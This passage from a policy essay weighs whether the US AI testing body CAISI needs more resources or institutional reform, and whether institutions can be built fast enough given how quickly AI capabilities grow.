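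Supporters of CAISI conclude from its difficulties that it needs more resources. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in June by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that CAISI "has the right focus but needs more capacity to do its work". The case for keeping the mission narrow is partly political, because a small body that measures catastrophic risks and cannot regulate anyone is much easier for both parties to support. Ball argues that the Biden administration made the whole subject of "AI safety" polarising by including misinformation and biased algorithms in it.

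The case for more resources is that the government has already given CAISI more work than it can do. The Institute for Progress lists the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI and estimates what each would require. It argues that important questions about AI go unanswered because companies have no reason to answer them and nobody in government has the resources. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames the shortage on uncompetitive pay, slow hiring and rigid procurement rules. These obstacles would all remain if the United States stopped testing models, which is strong evidence against the view that testing is the cause.

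But more money for tests would have done little about the Fable decision, because the officials who made it were not relying on CAISI's work. In the three-step model, the money would improve the step that was already strongest. The political response to the Hugging Face attack shows how testing can gain support after failures it would at best partly address. Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the attack "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported. The most obvious failures were OpenAI's slow detection and its late contact with the victim. A larger testing centre might help with detection, but it would not require anyone to contact Hugging Face.

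One way to avoid the problem is to give the testing body other duties as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" that would test models for dangerous capabilities and also coordinate the response to a crisis. Legislators who wanted to support testing could then build capacity for crisis response with some of the same money. The centre would need separate staff and a separate budget for crises, because otherwise testing, which produces results every month, would probably take most of the money.

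### Reforming institutions

More staff and money will not help much if an institution's routines are wrong for the job. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, that will study how institutions should change. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the pace of its effects on society to depend more on people and organisations than on advances in the models. They want a wide range of defences against AI's risks, and call resilience the most neglected of them.

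Kapoor and colleagues reject two common attitudes. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume that a powerful enough model will overcome every institutional obstacle, so those critics concentrate on slowing the models down. Other critics treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Medicine illustrates the problem with both attitudes. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials, and they want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe.

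The same question applies to a government that wants to act on AI tests. The human resources officer who rejected Jack Cable's application to the Pentagon was following a process, and a larger budget would have paid for more people to follow it. A ministry that needs weeks to agree on a public warning will waste an early test result, however many experts it employs. This part of their argument is the most useful for the dispute about testing because it explains why a government can spend more on capacity and still perform badly.

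Kapoor and colleagues want governments and researchers to keep testing models. They plan to run frequent evaluations of whether AI can do open-ended research, since they think most existing tests measure tasks whose results are easy to check. They hope these evaluations will give early warning of AI that can improve itself. People who put resilience at the centre of policy therefore still want better measurements, which fits the hypothesis that testing supports institution-building.

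Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* gives some support to the claim that institutional capacity is neglected, because it contrasts detailed plans for building and aligning powerful AI with vague ideas about preparing society for it. But that contrast also weakens the case against evaluations. If preparation is losing attention, it is losing it mainly to AI development, of which government testing is a very small part.

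### The objection from speed

Plans to build institutions may be too slow to keep up with AI. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. If passing a law and staffing a regulator took three years, then at that rate the tasks would be about 23 times as long by the time the regulator opened. On this view, governments should focus on watching the models, because they can do that now.

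*The Closing Window* (2026) strengthens the objection. It warns that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, and argues that they need to know when to act before a model becomes catastrophically dangerous or capable of automating AI research. Otherwise, a company could train and release such a model before any official knew it existed, and the government wouldn't know to use any emergency plan it had.

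But the monitoring it recommends also requires institutions. At a minimum, it calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. Somebody has to pass the laws that require these, read the reports and protect the employees. The paper also concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, so a government that relied on tests alone might not get its warning.

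Some public bodies can be ready quickly. Britain's taskforce became an institute in seven months. At the rate reported in 2025, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would have less than doubled in that time. But a laboratory that depends on companies' consent is easier to create than a regulator because it needs no new legal powers. Governments can also do some preparation in weeks, such as naming a lead agency and checking whom to call at each company.

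Another reply is that AI spreads more slowly than it improves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures make hospitals cautious, which gives their regulators time. But criminals and hostile states do not wait for safety reviews, so this reply is much weaker for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

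Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies gain time by releasing a model to a few users first. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, which is long enough to fix some software or warn hospitals, but only if the people who would do so are already in their jobs. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can deal with them, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. This makes delay more harmful and strengthens the case for starting early on institutions that take years to build.

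Speed is a problem for tests as well. UK AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, and two models had beaten it by the time the results came out. A power to shut down a data centre does not go out of date when a new model arrives, and a duty officer who knows how to use it can deal with models that nobody has tested.

Governments also don't have to settle how fast AI will advance before they begin. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brought together people who expect very rapid progress and people who expect a slower transition. They still disagreed about the long run but agreed on many of the policies needed in the near term.
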